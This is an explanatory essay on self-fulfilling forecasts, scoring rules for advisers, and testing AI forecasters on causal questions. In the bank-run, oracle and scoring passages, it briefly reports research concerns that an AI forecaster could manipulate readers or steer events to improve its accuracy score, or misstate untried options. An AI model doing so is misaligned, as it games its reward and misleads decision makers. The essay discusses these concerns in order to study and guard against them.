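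Suppose survival is worth $10 million and restructuring costs $2 million. Without advice, carrying on has an expected value of $4 million and restructuring $5 million, so the owner restructures. If she knew which row her company was in, she would restructure only if it was rescuable, and the expected value would rise to $7.2 million. An adviser who can tell her the row is therefore worth $2.2 million. One who can tell her only whether the company would fail if she carried on is still worth $1.8 million.

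This is a good reply to the third premise, and it makes sense of the objection that consequences are events too. An adviser who could fill in every column would know the effect of every option and give excellent advice. But only one column becomes an event, so the problem of the two countries with identical events remains. If the owner restructures and the company survives, nobody can observe whether it was rescuable or safe.

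The number of rows also grows quickly. With a options and c possible results, there can be up to cᵃ rows, so an energy minister with five options and ten possible fuel prices could face up to 100,000. The minister can choose well without a probability for each row, because the chance of each price under each option is enough, and that takes only 45 numbers.

### Forecasts that defeat or fulfil themselves

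Published forecasts affect other people's choices too. A forecast is self-defeating if the response to it makes the predicted event less likely, and self-fulfilling if the response makes the event more likely. For example, a forecast of a traffic jam is self-defeating when it leads drivers to avoid the road.

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible because people would react to them. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) describes how Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, responded in 1954 by proving that a forecast can allow for the reaction to it and still be correct. For example, suppose company owners work harder when they hear a higher probability of failure, so that announcing a probability p makes the true probability 0.9 − 0.8p. A forecast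 of 50% is then correct, because announcing it makes the true probability 50%.

Perdomo proves that a forecaster can always learn to make calibrated forecasts of this kind, even if people react abruptly and in ways the forecaster doesn't know in advance. But he shows that these forecasts can be very poor. In the example, the 50% forecast is no more informative than a coin flip, and half the companies fail. If the adviser announced a 100% chance of failure instead, only 10% would fail. The false alarm is much better for the owners, at least until they notice that nine alarms in ten are false and stop reacting.

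### Two correct forecasts of a bank run

Self-fulfilling forecasts create the opposite difficulty, because more than one forecast can be correct. Suppose a bank can pay out 60% of its deposits at short notice and fails if customers ask for more. In a normal week they ask for 10%. If a forecaster whom everyone trusts announces that the bank will fail, all its customers try to withdraw their money, and it fails. If the forecaster announces that it will survive, they withdraw no more than usual, and it survives.

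Both forecasts come true and get a perfect Brier score of 0, so accuracy gives the forecaster no reason to prefer the one that is better for the customers.

Now suppose that a reassuring forecast still leaves a 5% chance of a run for some other reason, while a forecast of failure always causes one. The best reassuring forecast is then a 5% chance of failure, which has an expected Brier score of 0.0475. Predicting failure still gets a perfect score of 0, so a forecaster who cared only about the score would predict failure and cause the run. Rubi and Johannes, two researchers writing on the AI safety website Alignment Forum, similarly worry that an AI forecaster rewarded for accuracy may have an incentive to make the world more predictable, whether or not that is good for people.

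A central bank can avoid this problem by getting the forecast privately and asking what would happen if it lent the bank money and what would happen if it didn't.

### Stable forecasts and good outcomes

Lenders, hospitals and websites make forecasts about people and then act on them. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls forecasts "performative" if they influence what they predict. One of its examples is a bank that charges a high interest rate to someone it considers likely to default, which makes default more likely.

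Let θ stand for the settings of a forecasting model, D(θ) for the pattern of data that appears once people act on its forecasts, and ℓ for the penalty for errors. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two properties that such a model can have:

- it is stable if no other settings would have a lower expected ℓ on the data D(θ) that it produced;
- it is optimal if no other settings would have a lower expected ℓ on the data that they themselves would produce.

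In an invented example, 30% of a group of borrowers would default at the bank's lowest interest rate. The bank raises the rate in response to a forecast default rate of f, which increases the actual default rate to 0.3 + 0.25f. The forecaster's penalty is the Brier score.

| Forecast of default | Actual default rate | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (stable) | 40% | 0.240 |
| 35% (optimal) | 38.75% | 0.239 |
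| 0% (fewest defaults) | 30% | 0.300 |

A forecaster scores best by being slightly wrong on purpose, because a lower forecast reduces defaults and so makes borrowers more predictable. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that all the usual scoring rules that reward honesty have this weakness. Under each of them, the best-scoring forecast is in some cases not the one that would come true, even when exactly one forecast would. For yes-or-no events, the paper also constructs rules that make the gap between these two forecasts arbitrarily small.

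"Optimal" here means only that the forecast scores best. The forecast that leads to the fewest defaults scores worst of the three. In a survey whose main title is also *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) distinguish learning from steering. A forecaster can reduce errors by understanding people better (learning) or by changing what they do (steering).

Many organisations deal with changing data by retraining their models. If the bank starts with a forecast of 0%, it observes a default rate of 30% and updates its forecast to 30%. As it keeps retraining, the default rate rises to 37.5%, then to about 39.4%, and approaches 40%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a stable point if the penalty function is suitably curved and people don't react too strongly to changes in the model. The bank's forecast of 40% will then be well calibrated, but the bank won't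 be able to tell from its records that the forecast itself causes a quarter of the defaults.

A central bank has a version of this problem with inflation, because it raises interest rates when its staff forecast high inflation. *Forecasting with Feedback* (Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu, 2024) shows that if the staff are unsure how strongly the bank will react, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is biased. In a simplified version of the paper's model, inflation will be 6 points above target if the bank does nothing. For each point above target the staff forecast, the bank's reaction lowers inflation by either 0 or 2 points, with equal probability. If they forecast 3 points, inflation ends up 6 or 0 points above target, so the forecast is right on average but always misses by 3, a squared error of 9. If they forecast 2.4, inflation ends up 6 or 1.2 points above target. This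 forecast is too low on average, but its expected squared error is 7.2.

Neither forecast gives the bank the number it most needs, the 6 points of excess inflation it would face if it did nothing. Feedback also makes it hard to judge the staff afterwards. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu find that higher inflation forecasts by the Federal Reserve's staff were associated with higher inflation in the late 1980s, but the relationship had turned negative by the mid-2000s and later nearly disappeared. They think uncertainty about the policy response could explain part of this, though they don't rule out other causes.

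### Accurate models that harm patients

Feedback does the most damage when a hospital judges a model's safety by its accuracy. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. To spare some patients the side effects, the hospital decides to treat only those with the longest predicted survival. Patients with slow-growing tumours live longer, so they keep the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients whom radiotherapy helped.

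With invented survival rates and equal numbers of each kind of patient, the result looks like this:

| Who gets radiotherapy | Survival, slow-growing | Survival, fast-growing | Survival overall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Slow-growing tumours only | 60% | 20% | 40% | 0.71 |

The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better because the hospital has widened the gap between the groups. An administrator who monitored only the AUC would think the model was a success.

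van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when this happens in a simple setting with one treatment and one yes-or-no fact about each patient. The hospital must previously have treated everyone or no one, the new rule must treat one group but not the other, and the mix of patients must stay the same. If the treatment never makes survival less likely, a rule that reserves it for patients with a good prognosis can't lower the AUC. The rule is harmful if it withdraws the treatment from people who benefited from it. In simulations, harmful rules sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1 without unusually large treatment effects. The researchers haven't proved the result for models with many patient characteristics or for hospitals whose earlier treatment decisions varied, and they didn't test it on real patients.

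A good model can also look as if it is failing. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a 40% risk of a heart attack and the others 10%. The clinic uses a model to identify the first group and gives them a new drug that halves their risk. Heart attacks fall from 25% to 15% of all patients, but the model's AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60. If the clinic dropped the model because of its lower AUC, it would lose a tool that was helping to prevent heart attacks.

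Checking calibration catches only some of these failures. The cancer model predicted 40% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 20% of those patients now survive, so a check would reveal that something had changed. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model in their setting is calibrated both before and after a hospital adopts it, any treatment changes the hospital made were limited to patients for whom the treatment makes no difference. However, if the hospital retrains the cancer model on its new records, the model will correctly predict 20% and pass every later check, while the hospital continues to withhold a useful treatment. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model stable.

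Doctors can also lose the chance to learn that a forecast has become outdated. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a rule that denies patients a machine that oxygenates their blood if their predicted chance of survival is below 10%. If the machines improve, some of these patients might survive with one, but the hospital won't find out because it never tries. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* counts a forecast as self-fulfilling if acting on it led to the patient's death, even if the patient would have died anyway. Nobody can tell from the records whether a patient who died this way would otherwise have survived.

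### A warning that destroys insurance

A correct forecast can do harm even if it doesn't change the event. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, each person has $400,000, including a house worth $300,000. One house burns down each year, and nobody knows which it will be. Everyone pays $300 into a fund that will rebuild it.

Now suppose that, before anyone has paid, a perfect forecaster publicly announces whose house will burn. That house's owner can no longer get insurance, and nobody else needs it. The fire does the same damage, but one person bears the whole loss. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect, after Jack Hirshleifer, who described it in 1971. It doesn't contradict Blackwell's result, which applies only to people making decisions alone.

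A common way to represent people's dislike of risk is to assume they value money by its logarithm. On that assumption, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $300,000 is as bad as losing about $554 for certain. Insurance costs $300, so before anyone knows whose house it is, each person should be willing to pay up to $254 to stop the announcement.

That calculation assumes the owner can't do anything about the fire. If the warning enabled the owner to save more than about $89,000 of the house's value, everyone would be better off with the announcement than with the insurance. Having both would be better still, and is possible if the forecaster waits to announce the fire until everyone has paid into the fund. Likewise, a public forecast that the strait will certainly close is much less harmful to importers who have already insured themselves against expensive oil.

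### Forecasts made as if nobody would read them

People also judge forecasters by their forecasts, which is harder when a forecast influences the outcome. Suppose an investor as widely followed as Warren Buffett warns that private equity funds, which buy companies outside the stock market, will earn poor returns. The funds have found ten companies to buy, with expected returns of 20%, 18% and so on down to 2%, for an average of 11%. After the warning, investors withdraw half of their money and the value of stakes in the funds falls, so the warning seems right at first. But the funds can now afford only five companies. They buy the best five, whose average return is 16%, and the warning ends up looking foolish. Neither result shows whether 11% was a good forecast of what the funds would have earned without the warning.

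One way to test such a forecaster is to keep its forecasts sealed until the events are over. This prevents the forecasts from influencing anyone, but also means nobody can use them to make decisions. AI safety researchers have looked for a way to get the benefits of both sealed and open forecasts. They call an AI that only answers questions an oracle, and worry that a capable one might choose answers that manipulate its readers.

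Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a "counterfactual oracle", which works as follows. After the oracle gives its answer, a random process occasionally hides it from everyone. When that happens, an automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise people read the answer, but the oracle gets no reward. If F is the quantity in question, o is the answer, S is a scoring rule that rewards honesty, and I is 1 when the answer is hidden and 0 when it isn't, the reward is

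R = I × S(F, o)

The best answer is therefore the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that this removes the incentive to make self-fulfilling forecasts, because what readers do with an answer can no longer affect the reward.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people could read a forecast, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6, the trained network predicts 6, which is correct if nobody reads it. If people do read it, the company earns 7.8. To be correct when published, the forecast would have to be 10.5, the only value that equals the resulting profit.

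A warning is useful when people act on it and prevent what it predicts. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when people ask an oracle about future risks, they want self-defeating predictions. Such an oracle could predict, without paradox, that the owner's company will fail if she never sees the answer. She could then read the answer and restructure the company.

But she learns only what would happen without the forecast, not whether restructuring would work. Likewise, if the energy minister would release the reserves without any advice, the oracle's forecast of fuel prices will reflect their release, and the minister will learn nothing about the effect of keeping them. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge a similar limit in medicine, where an oracle can usefully predict whether a treatment will work only if someone tries the treatment whenever the answer is hidden.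 On those occasions the decision maker also has to manage without the forecast and can't ask a second oracle instead, because the first might take the second one's answer into account.

Rubi and Johannes show that having several oracles can bring back self-fulfilling forecasts. Suppose OpenAI and Google DeepMind each ask their own oracle about the price of computer chips. Each oracle ignores the influence of its own answer but accounts for the other's, so both can forecast a price that turns out to be right only because people believe the forecast. To prevent this, the oracles would have to predict what would happen in a world where nobody could build an oracle. Rubi and Johannes don't know how to train an AI to do that, and a forecast about a world without such systems would do little to help a government decide how to regulate them.

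## How to check advice about actions nobody took

The argument's fourth premise is that a good record of forecasting events is weak evidence of skill at forecasting the effects of actions. Forecasters build their records on questions whose answers eventually become known. Suppose the energy minister asks an adviser how likely petrol is to stay below 2.50 a litre this winter if the government releases its reserves, and how likely if it keeps them. If the minister releases them, anyone can check the first forecast at the end of the winter, but nobody can check the second. After a hundred such decisions, the adviser's record covers only the hundred options that ministers chose.

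### How a lie can improve an adviser's score

This gap in the record becomes more serious when the adviser wants a good score. Suppose petrol has a 60% chance of staying below 2.50 with a release and a 10% chance without one. The minister picks whichever option the adviser rates higher, then calculates the Brier score of the forecast for that option.

An honest adviser expects a score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. An adviser who claims that a release has no chance of working, but tells the truth about keeping the reserves, expects 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Lower scores are better, so the adviser benefits from lying. The minister keeps the reserves, petrol probably becomes expensive, and the adviser's forecast looks good. The false claim about the release doesn't affect the score because the minister never tries a release.

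Othman and Sandholm pointed out this problem in 2010. Paying advisers for improving on an existing forecast stops them from gaining on easy questions, but it doesn't solve the problem. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that will invest in either solar or wind power, whichever seems more likely to make a profit. The current forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance and wind a two-fifths chance. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one third.

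If she says so, the company chooses wind. She hasn't improved the forecast for wind, so she earns nothing. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and she can expect to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast, on a scale where a perfect forecast scores 1. Everything she said about solar was true, but the company has made the worse investment. The conditional markets described earlier have the same weakness, because traders get their money back on any option that isn't chosen. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* therefore calls such manipulation "costless".

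An AI forecaster could give bad advice of this kind without intending to deceive. If its developers train it only on the results of options that people chose, the training won't correct its forecasts about the other options.

### Giving every option a chance

Chen and colleagues prove that scores can reliably reward honest forecasts about every option only if the decision maker might choose each of them. Dynomight's proof about cancelled bets uses the same idea, that people have no reason to be accurate about an option nobody will ever try.

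They also show how to calculate a score that works. Let R(a) be the chance that the decision maker picks option a, and let S(a) be the expected score of the forecast for that option if the decision maker picks it. The decision maker divides the score by R(a), so the adviser's expected total is

Σₐ R(a) × S(a) / R(a) = Σₐ S(a)

R(a) cancels out, so the adviser expects the same total score as if the minister could try every option and score every forecast. The adviser can't improve that total by steering the minister towards one option.

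Suppose the minister now follows the adviser's forecasts 90% of the time and does the opposite the other 10%. The table gives the adviser's expected Brier score in the petrol example.

| How the minister decides and scores | Honest adviser | Lying adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the forecasts | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Follows them 90% of the time | 0.225 | 0.141 |
| Follows them 90% of the time and divides each score by the option's chance | 0.33 | 0.69 |

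Randomising isn't enough by itself. The adviser still gains by lying in the second row because the minister tests the lie only one time in ten. Dividing the score by the option's chance of being chosen makes that test count ten times as much. The adviser then loses 0.36 by lying, the square of the 60-point error.

Chen and colleagues compare the minister to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question in each exam. If some questions are more likely to be marked, students will neglect the rest. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being marked and dividing the marks for the chosen question by its chance.

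### What random decisions cost

The chance of going against the advice can be as small as the decision maker likes, as long as it isn't zero. If the worse option costs D more on average than the better one, choosing it with probability ε adds εD to the expected cost. In the earlier stockpile example, stockpiling cost $3 billion and doing nothing had an expected cost of $0.8 billion, so D was $2.2 billion. A 1% chance of stockpiling would add $22 million to the expected cost.

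That could be worth it to get honest advice on such a large decision. But one time in a hundred, the minister would have to spend $3 billion on a stockpile that advisers had recommended against, and explain to voters that a random draw required it. If advisers expect the minister to ignore the draw, it gives them no extra reason to be honest.

Small chances also make the scores erratic. If an option has a 1% chance of being chosen, any penalty for a forecast about it is multiplied by 100, so a single draw could wipe out years of an adviser's earnings. The proof assumes that experts care only about their average pay, but many real advisers would refuse such terms. It also assumes that experts think only about their current forecast, but a trader who can forecast several times may profit by misleading the others first and correcting them later.

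Randomising loses the least when the options are about equally good, because D is then close to zero. A foundation with more good applications than money could draw lots among the borderline ones and lose very little. If it funded 50 out of 100, it could compare the funded and unfunded groups to see whether an adviser had been right about the average effect of a grant. The comparison would be rough, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points for an outcome that happens half the time.

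Decision makers who can't randomise can ask one expert for a recommendation instead of forecasts. Chen and colleagues show that this can work without randomness for many kinds of decision maker, including anyone who wants the highest expected value. For example, if the energy company promised the expert 1% of its profits, she would have an incentive to recommend the better investment. But the company wouldn't learn how much better it was. It also couldn't tell afterwards whether she had been well informed, because it would never see the profits from the investment it rejected.

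### How AI forecasters do on questions with an "if"

Conditional questions are easier to check than causal ones, because a forecast of B if A happens can be scored whenever A happens. Still, little is known about how well AI forecasters answer them. Alexander reports the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that the models of about a year ago did significantly worse on such questions, though he gives no figures. He adds that the models didn't seem to fully understand what a conditional question was. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement rather than a sudden leap. In November 2026 they thought AI was still worse than the top superforecasters at these questions, and they wouldn't guess whether it was better or worse than an average smart person. They expected a new benchmark to give a clearer answer within a few months.

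The Institute published older figures for a closely related task in *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark. The researchers took pairs of ordinary questions and asked models for the probability of every combination of answers. To do this well, a model has to account for which events are linked. For example, whether American shares reach a record high has a lot to do with whether America enters a recession, but little to do with whether Spain wins the World Cup.

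On ordinary questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096 and the best model had 0.122. With the combined questions included, the superforecasters had 0.076 and the best model had 0.130, so the gap was about twice as wide. The superforecasters didn't answer the combined questions themselves. The researchers multiplied their separate forecasts as if the events were independent, which probably understates the superforecasters' accuracy.

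Forecasts of combinations matter for decisions because a conditional forecast is the ratio

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

When A is unlikely, a small error in P(A and B) becomes a large error in the conditional forecast, which is P(A and B) divided by P(A). If P(A) is 5%, an error of 1 percentage point in P(A and B) shifts the conditional forecast by 20 points. That 1-point error adds only 0.0001 to the expected Brier score for P(A and B), so a model could score almost perfectly on that question and still badly mislead someone who is considering A.

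Models have become much better at ordinary questions since 2024, and they may well have improved at questions about actions nobody took. The Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 announcement of parity with superforecasters doesn't show that they have, because the Institute's October 2025 description of the benchmark lists only ordinary dataset and market questions.

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that no benchmark tests how well a forecaster decides what to ask. In the company's trials, AI systems wrote questions that missed the political context or relied on data that didn't exist. The company has an interest in finding such faults, but a minister still needs someone to suggest options before anyone can forecast their results.

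Conditional forecasts can be partly checked before any outcome is known. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, a guide for its customers, describes an ordinary forecast as "a blend of the branches", meaning the average of the conditional forecasts, weighted by the probability of each branch. If a system gives the strait a 40% chance of closing, and a recession a 50% chance with a closure and 20% without one, its ordinary forecast of a recession has to be 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 20% = 32%. If it answers 45%, it has made a mistake somewhere. Even if it answers 32%, both conditional forecasts could still be wrong in ways that cancel out.

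### Replaying a game with one change

To score forecasts for both options, researchers need a world in which both can happen. The Institute uses Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, in which rival civilisations found cities, develop technologies and fight wars. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) gives forecasters a detailed report on the first 60 turns of a game and asks about later turns. A typical question is whether a civilisation called Komi will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The computer then plays on, which provides the answers immediately.

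Researchers can use the game to test all three kinds of forecast. Ordinary questions are about what will happen next. For conditional questions, researchers can count how often two events occur together across many games. For causal questions, they copy a saved game, change one thing, let the computer play on, and score the forecasts against what happens.

In one test, Lee and colleagues switched a civilisation's government to a republic. In another, they added 500 gold to its treasury, more than the richest civilisation had at turn 60 in their sample game. They compared forecasts from nine 2025 models with and without information about the change. The information brought every model's forecasts closer to what happened in the changed game, by an average of 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

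Those gains are encouraging but small, and they come from a comparison with forecasts that ignored the change altogether, which are easy to beat. The researchers also checked whether a model was reacting to the change itself or just to the "if" in the question. When they gave Claude Opus 4.5 a condition that changed nothing, its Brier score was 0.165, almost the same as the 0.169 it got with no condition. With the real switch to a republic, the score rose to 0.360. The model was evidently responding to the content of the condition, but a score of 0.360 doesn't show that it was accurate, since answering 50% to everything would score 0.25.

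The game has no useful human comparison yet, because only ten people tried some of its ordinary questions, and their average forecast was no better than spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers. The first release also leaves out the conditional questions, so researchers can't yet use the game to test whether a model confuses a conditional question with a causal one.

Each changed game also ran only once, so its outcome depended partly on luck. Lee and colleagues suggest replaying the same position many times with different random numbers, which is possible in a game but not for a real country's winter. For an event with about a 50% chance, 100 replays of each version would estimate the effect of a change with a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and 2,000 replays of each would reduce that to about 1.6.

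### What would carry over from the game

Forecasting the real world is harder than forecasting Freeciv, so scores from the game won't carry over, but Alexander hopes the differences between them will. If a model does much worse on causal questions than on ordinary ones in the game, it may do worse by a similar amount outside it. For ordinary questions, some evidence suggests that the game measures a skill that matters elsewhere. Across 30 models, Freeciv scores had a correlation of 0.43 with scores on ForecastBench's dataset questions, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Nobody has a real-world ranking on causal questions to compare with.

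Knowledge of what actions cause is the part least likely to carry over from the game to real decisions. Freeciv's rules are public and never change, so a model may have learned from its training data exactly what effects a republic has. The computer-controlled players also follow fixed rules, and Lee and colleagues warn that skill at forecasting them may not transfer to opponents who adapt as people do. The effect of releasing oil reserves, for example, depends on traders, drivers and foreign governments, all of whom may change their behaviour because they expect the release.

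The game is therefore better at identifying bad advisers than at confirming good ones. A model that can't work out the effect of 500 gold under published rules shouldn't be trusted with the national reserves, but getting the answer right doesn't show that it knows anything about oil markets.

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found that in Freeciv, more capable models made worse forecasts of quantities that grow faster and faster but can suddenly collapse, as also happens in finance and epidemics. When models forecast a civilisation's treasury, they also gave a low figure, with only a 10% chance that the real value would fall below it. For the most distant turns, the real value fell below that figure about half the time. A shock like the closure of a strait can cause this kind of sudden break, so a model's general ability may be a poor guide to the quality of its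 advice in a crisis.

### Decision forecasts

FutureSearch tries to get causal answers from an AI forecaster by restricting when people ask for them and changing how they ask. It calls the results decision forecasts and says they require four assumptions, which an energy minister would only partly satisfy.

| Assumption | Why FutureSearch requires it | Does it hold for the minister? |
|---|---|---|
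| One person decides | With a committee, the forecaster starts to think about what would make it say yes | Not if the cabinet has to agree |
| That person supplies the context | The forecaster can add little without it | Yes, if the minister can share secret information |
| The decision is soon | Otherwise the forecaster has to imagine what happens before it | Yes |
| The decision is hard to reverse | Otherwise "no" this month may become "yes" next month | Partly, since the minister can halt a release but not easily refill the tanks |

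These assumptions limit confounding. If the forecaster knows everything the decision maker knows, and nothing else happens before the decision, then the forecaster learns very little about the state of the world from the choice. That removes most of the reason for a conditional forecast to differ from a causal one, as the two did for the pause in AI training. The last assumption keeps the options distinct, so that the forecaster is comparing a release with no release.

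The model should be instructed to imagine that it is in the room with the decision maker, who will decide soon, and that it will influence them. It should forecast the outcome under each option as a separate hypothetical, counting all the effects of the choice, including other people's reactions. For example, a public grant may attract other donors.

Users can change these instructions, because a question about the effect of a donation can have several correct answers, depending on the details of the gift. An anonymous gift won't attract other donors by showing confidence in the project, and a donor who also plans to advise the charity may achieve more than one who only sends money. FutureSearch recommends the method for grantmaking, which nearly always meets the assumptions because the funder has the application, decides within a fixed period and can't easily get the money back.

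FutureSearch says its approach comes from practice, not theory. As evidence, it offers its forecaster's record on ordinary events and its impression that the model's reasoning is as good as a great human adviser's. It doesn't report a direct test of the causal answers. A donor choosing between gifts of $0, $100 and $1,000 will see the result of only one of them. Even a long run of accurate forecasts for the chosen amounts wouldn't show that the system was right about the others. One possible test is to present the changes in Freeciv as a ruler's decisions and compare the system's forecasts with the replayed games.

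### Combining many conditional forecasts

The researchers Alexander spoke to weren't excited about simply telling a model to answer the causal question. They described an alternative, forecasting each combination of confounders separately, which amounts to using the adjustment formula. Ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 combinations, which would require 2,048 forecasts of the result, one with the action and one without it for each combination. The formula would also require 1,023 probabilities for the combinations themselves, since the last one follows from the rest. Alexander expects the extra cost to be small, but FutureSearch's forecast about colds cost $8, and at that price 3,071 separate forecasts would come to almost $25,000. A minister might pay that, but few charities would. The cost would be far lower if one round of research could serve all the forecasts.

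The individual forecasts are hard to check because most of the 1,024 combinations will never occur, so almost none of the forecasts can ever be scored. If the model is wrong about how oil prices affect the economy, the same error will appear in every branch, and averaging won't remove it.

The model may also omit a confounder. Suppose it leaves out a hidden fuel shortage that is 30 percentage points more likely when a minister rations petrol than when the minister doesn't, and that raises the chance of queues by 50 points. The method will then overstate the effect of rationing on queues by 0.3 × 50 = 15 points, however accurate the forecasts are. Adding factors could guard against this, but each yes-or-no factor doubles the number of branches. In Freeciv, researchers could measure how much these problems matter by comparing the combined forecast with the effect they see when they replay the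 game.

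## Whether a better forecaster would also be a better adviser

A simple argument suggests that every good enough event forecaster is also a good adviser, in which case decision makers wouldn't need to test advice separately. The consequences of a decision are themselves events. For example, petrol either will or won't cost more than 2.50 a litre in June, and a forecaster who is right about every event will be right about that one. This is the strongest objection to the fourth premise, that a good record on events is weak evidence of skill on effects. How well the objection works depends on how good the forecaster is.

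### What the objection needs from each grade of forecaster

A perfect forecaster of events knows what petrol will cost in June, but may not know what it would have cost if the minister had chosen differently. To tell apart the two countries with identical events, the forecaster would also have to be right about futures that never happen. Such a forecaster would make an excellent adviser, but anyone who raises the objection in this form has assumed skill at predicting the effects of decisions rather than deriving it from skill at predicting events.

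Experiments support the objection better. Suppose the ministry plans to offer free bus passes in 50 of 100 towns, chosen by lot, and then compare how much petrol people buy in the two groups. The difference is an event, so a perfect forecaster could report it a year early. Apart from chance differences between the groups, it is also the average effect of the passes. The ministry would still have to hold the trial, since otherwise there would be no result to foresee, but it could start preparing a national scheme at once. For recurring decisions, a ministry willing to draw lots could learn most average effects from a perfect forecaster in this way, but a minister with only one national reserve can't use this method.

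A forecaster that gives only the best attainable probabilities can provide more information about the minister's options than a perfect forecaster can. If the perfect forecaster is certain that the minister won't release the reserves, it has no forecast conditional on a release. The other forecaster might give a release a 30% chance, and a release followed by cheap petrol a 21% chance, which makes cheap petrol 70% likely if there is a release. It can do the same for any combination of checkable events, which supplies the probabilities needed for the adjustment formula. But somebody still has to know which events are confounders, and some confounders, such as a minister's private motives, may never become checkable events.

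The word "attainable" also strengthens the objection. Suppose the minister announces a release that nobody expected. The best forecast of next month's price now depends on how releases affect prices. If anyone could work out that effect from today's evidence, a forecaster that always gives the best attainable probability must have worked it out too. So such a forecaster would know as much about effects as the evidence allows, provided that its forecasts remained the best attainable after any surprise.

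Real AI forecasters are far from perfect. At most they beat the best humans on average, and a forecaster can do that while being worse on some kinds of question. Suppose a contest has 1,000 questions, 50 of which are about the results of new policies. On the other 950, an AI has a Brier score of 0.08 and human experts have 0.10, where lower is better. On the 50 policy questions, the AI scores 0.30, worse than answering 50% every time, and the humans score 0.20. The AI still wins the contest, with an overall score of 0.091 to the humans' 0.105.

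### What a forecaster must know to cope with any change

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a version of the point about surprises. They consider an agent, meaning anything that makes choices to achieve a goal, and then change the world around it, for example by forcing a variable to take a particular value or shifting it by a fixed amount. The agent is told what has changed but can't practise in the new conditions. Its regret is how much worse its choice turns out than the best possible one.

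They prove that if an agent has no regret after any change of this kind, its choices reveal the causal structure of everything that affects its success, and all the probabilities. This holds for almost every decision problem of the type they study. The exceptions are finely balanced cases in which a variable affects the outcome without ever affecting its average value.

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent switches from one choice to another. Suppose an agent bets each week on whether drivers will queue for petrol, and wins a point when it is right. It hears that someone has imposed rationing, and it bets on queues. Then it hears that there is also a chance q that someone will prevent queues altogether. If r is the chance of queues under imposed rationing, the overall chance is now (1 − q)r, and an agent without regret stops betting on queues when this falls to a half.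 If it switches when q reaches 0.375, then

r = 0.5 / (1 − 0.375) = 0.8

The agent's bets have revealed P(queues | do(rationing)), a causal forecast that nobody asked it for.

When an agent has a little regret, the reconstruction is approximate, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret. Weak causal links may be impossible to recover. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to choose well after such changes. They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor has to judge each patient's risk without experimenting, and can do so reliably only by knowing how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

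| What the theorem assumes | Does a forecasting contest meet the assumption? |
|---|---|
| The agent's choice doesn't affect the outcome | Usually, because few contest forecasts influence events |
| The best choice depends on how the world works | Yes |
| The agent knows what has changed | Often, from the news |
| The agent does well after changes to every relevant variable | No |

The result depends mostly on the last assumption. Contest questions are about the actual world, where most variables change for their usual reasons and not because someone intervened. Richens and Everitt contrast their result with the causal hierarchy theorem, which says that knowing the probabilities of everything that happens without intervention is almost never enough to work out the effects of every intervention. A forecaster could win contests for years knowing only those probabilities.

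Still, forecasters sometimes face abrupt changes that past patterns don't cover, such as the tariffs of 2025 and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. A good score in those months is better evidence of causal knowledge than the same score in quiet months, so it would be useful for contests to report it separately. Such a score wouldn't be proof, because a war changes many things at once, while the theorem requires separate changes to each variable. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent able to cope with fewer changes would reveal only part of the causal structure.

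The minister's own choice is also unlike a bet, because releasing oil is meant to change the price. The 2024 theorem excludes decisions like this, though Richens and Everitt expected it to extend to them. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper with such an extension. Neither theorem guarantees that training an AI will give it a causal model. If two causal explanations fit its training data equally well, more training on the same data won't reveal which is right, however much the AI would gain from knowing.

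A related theorem suggests that a record of getting things done would be better evidence than a record of answering questions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that pursues goals with up to n steps and succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Its choices reveal the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

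√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

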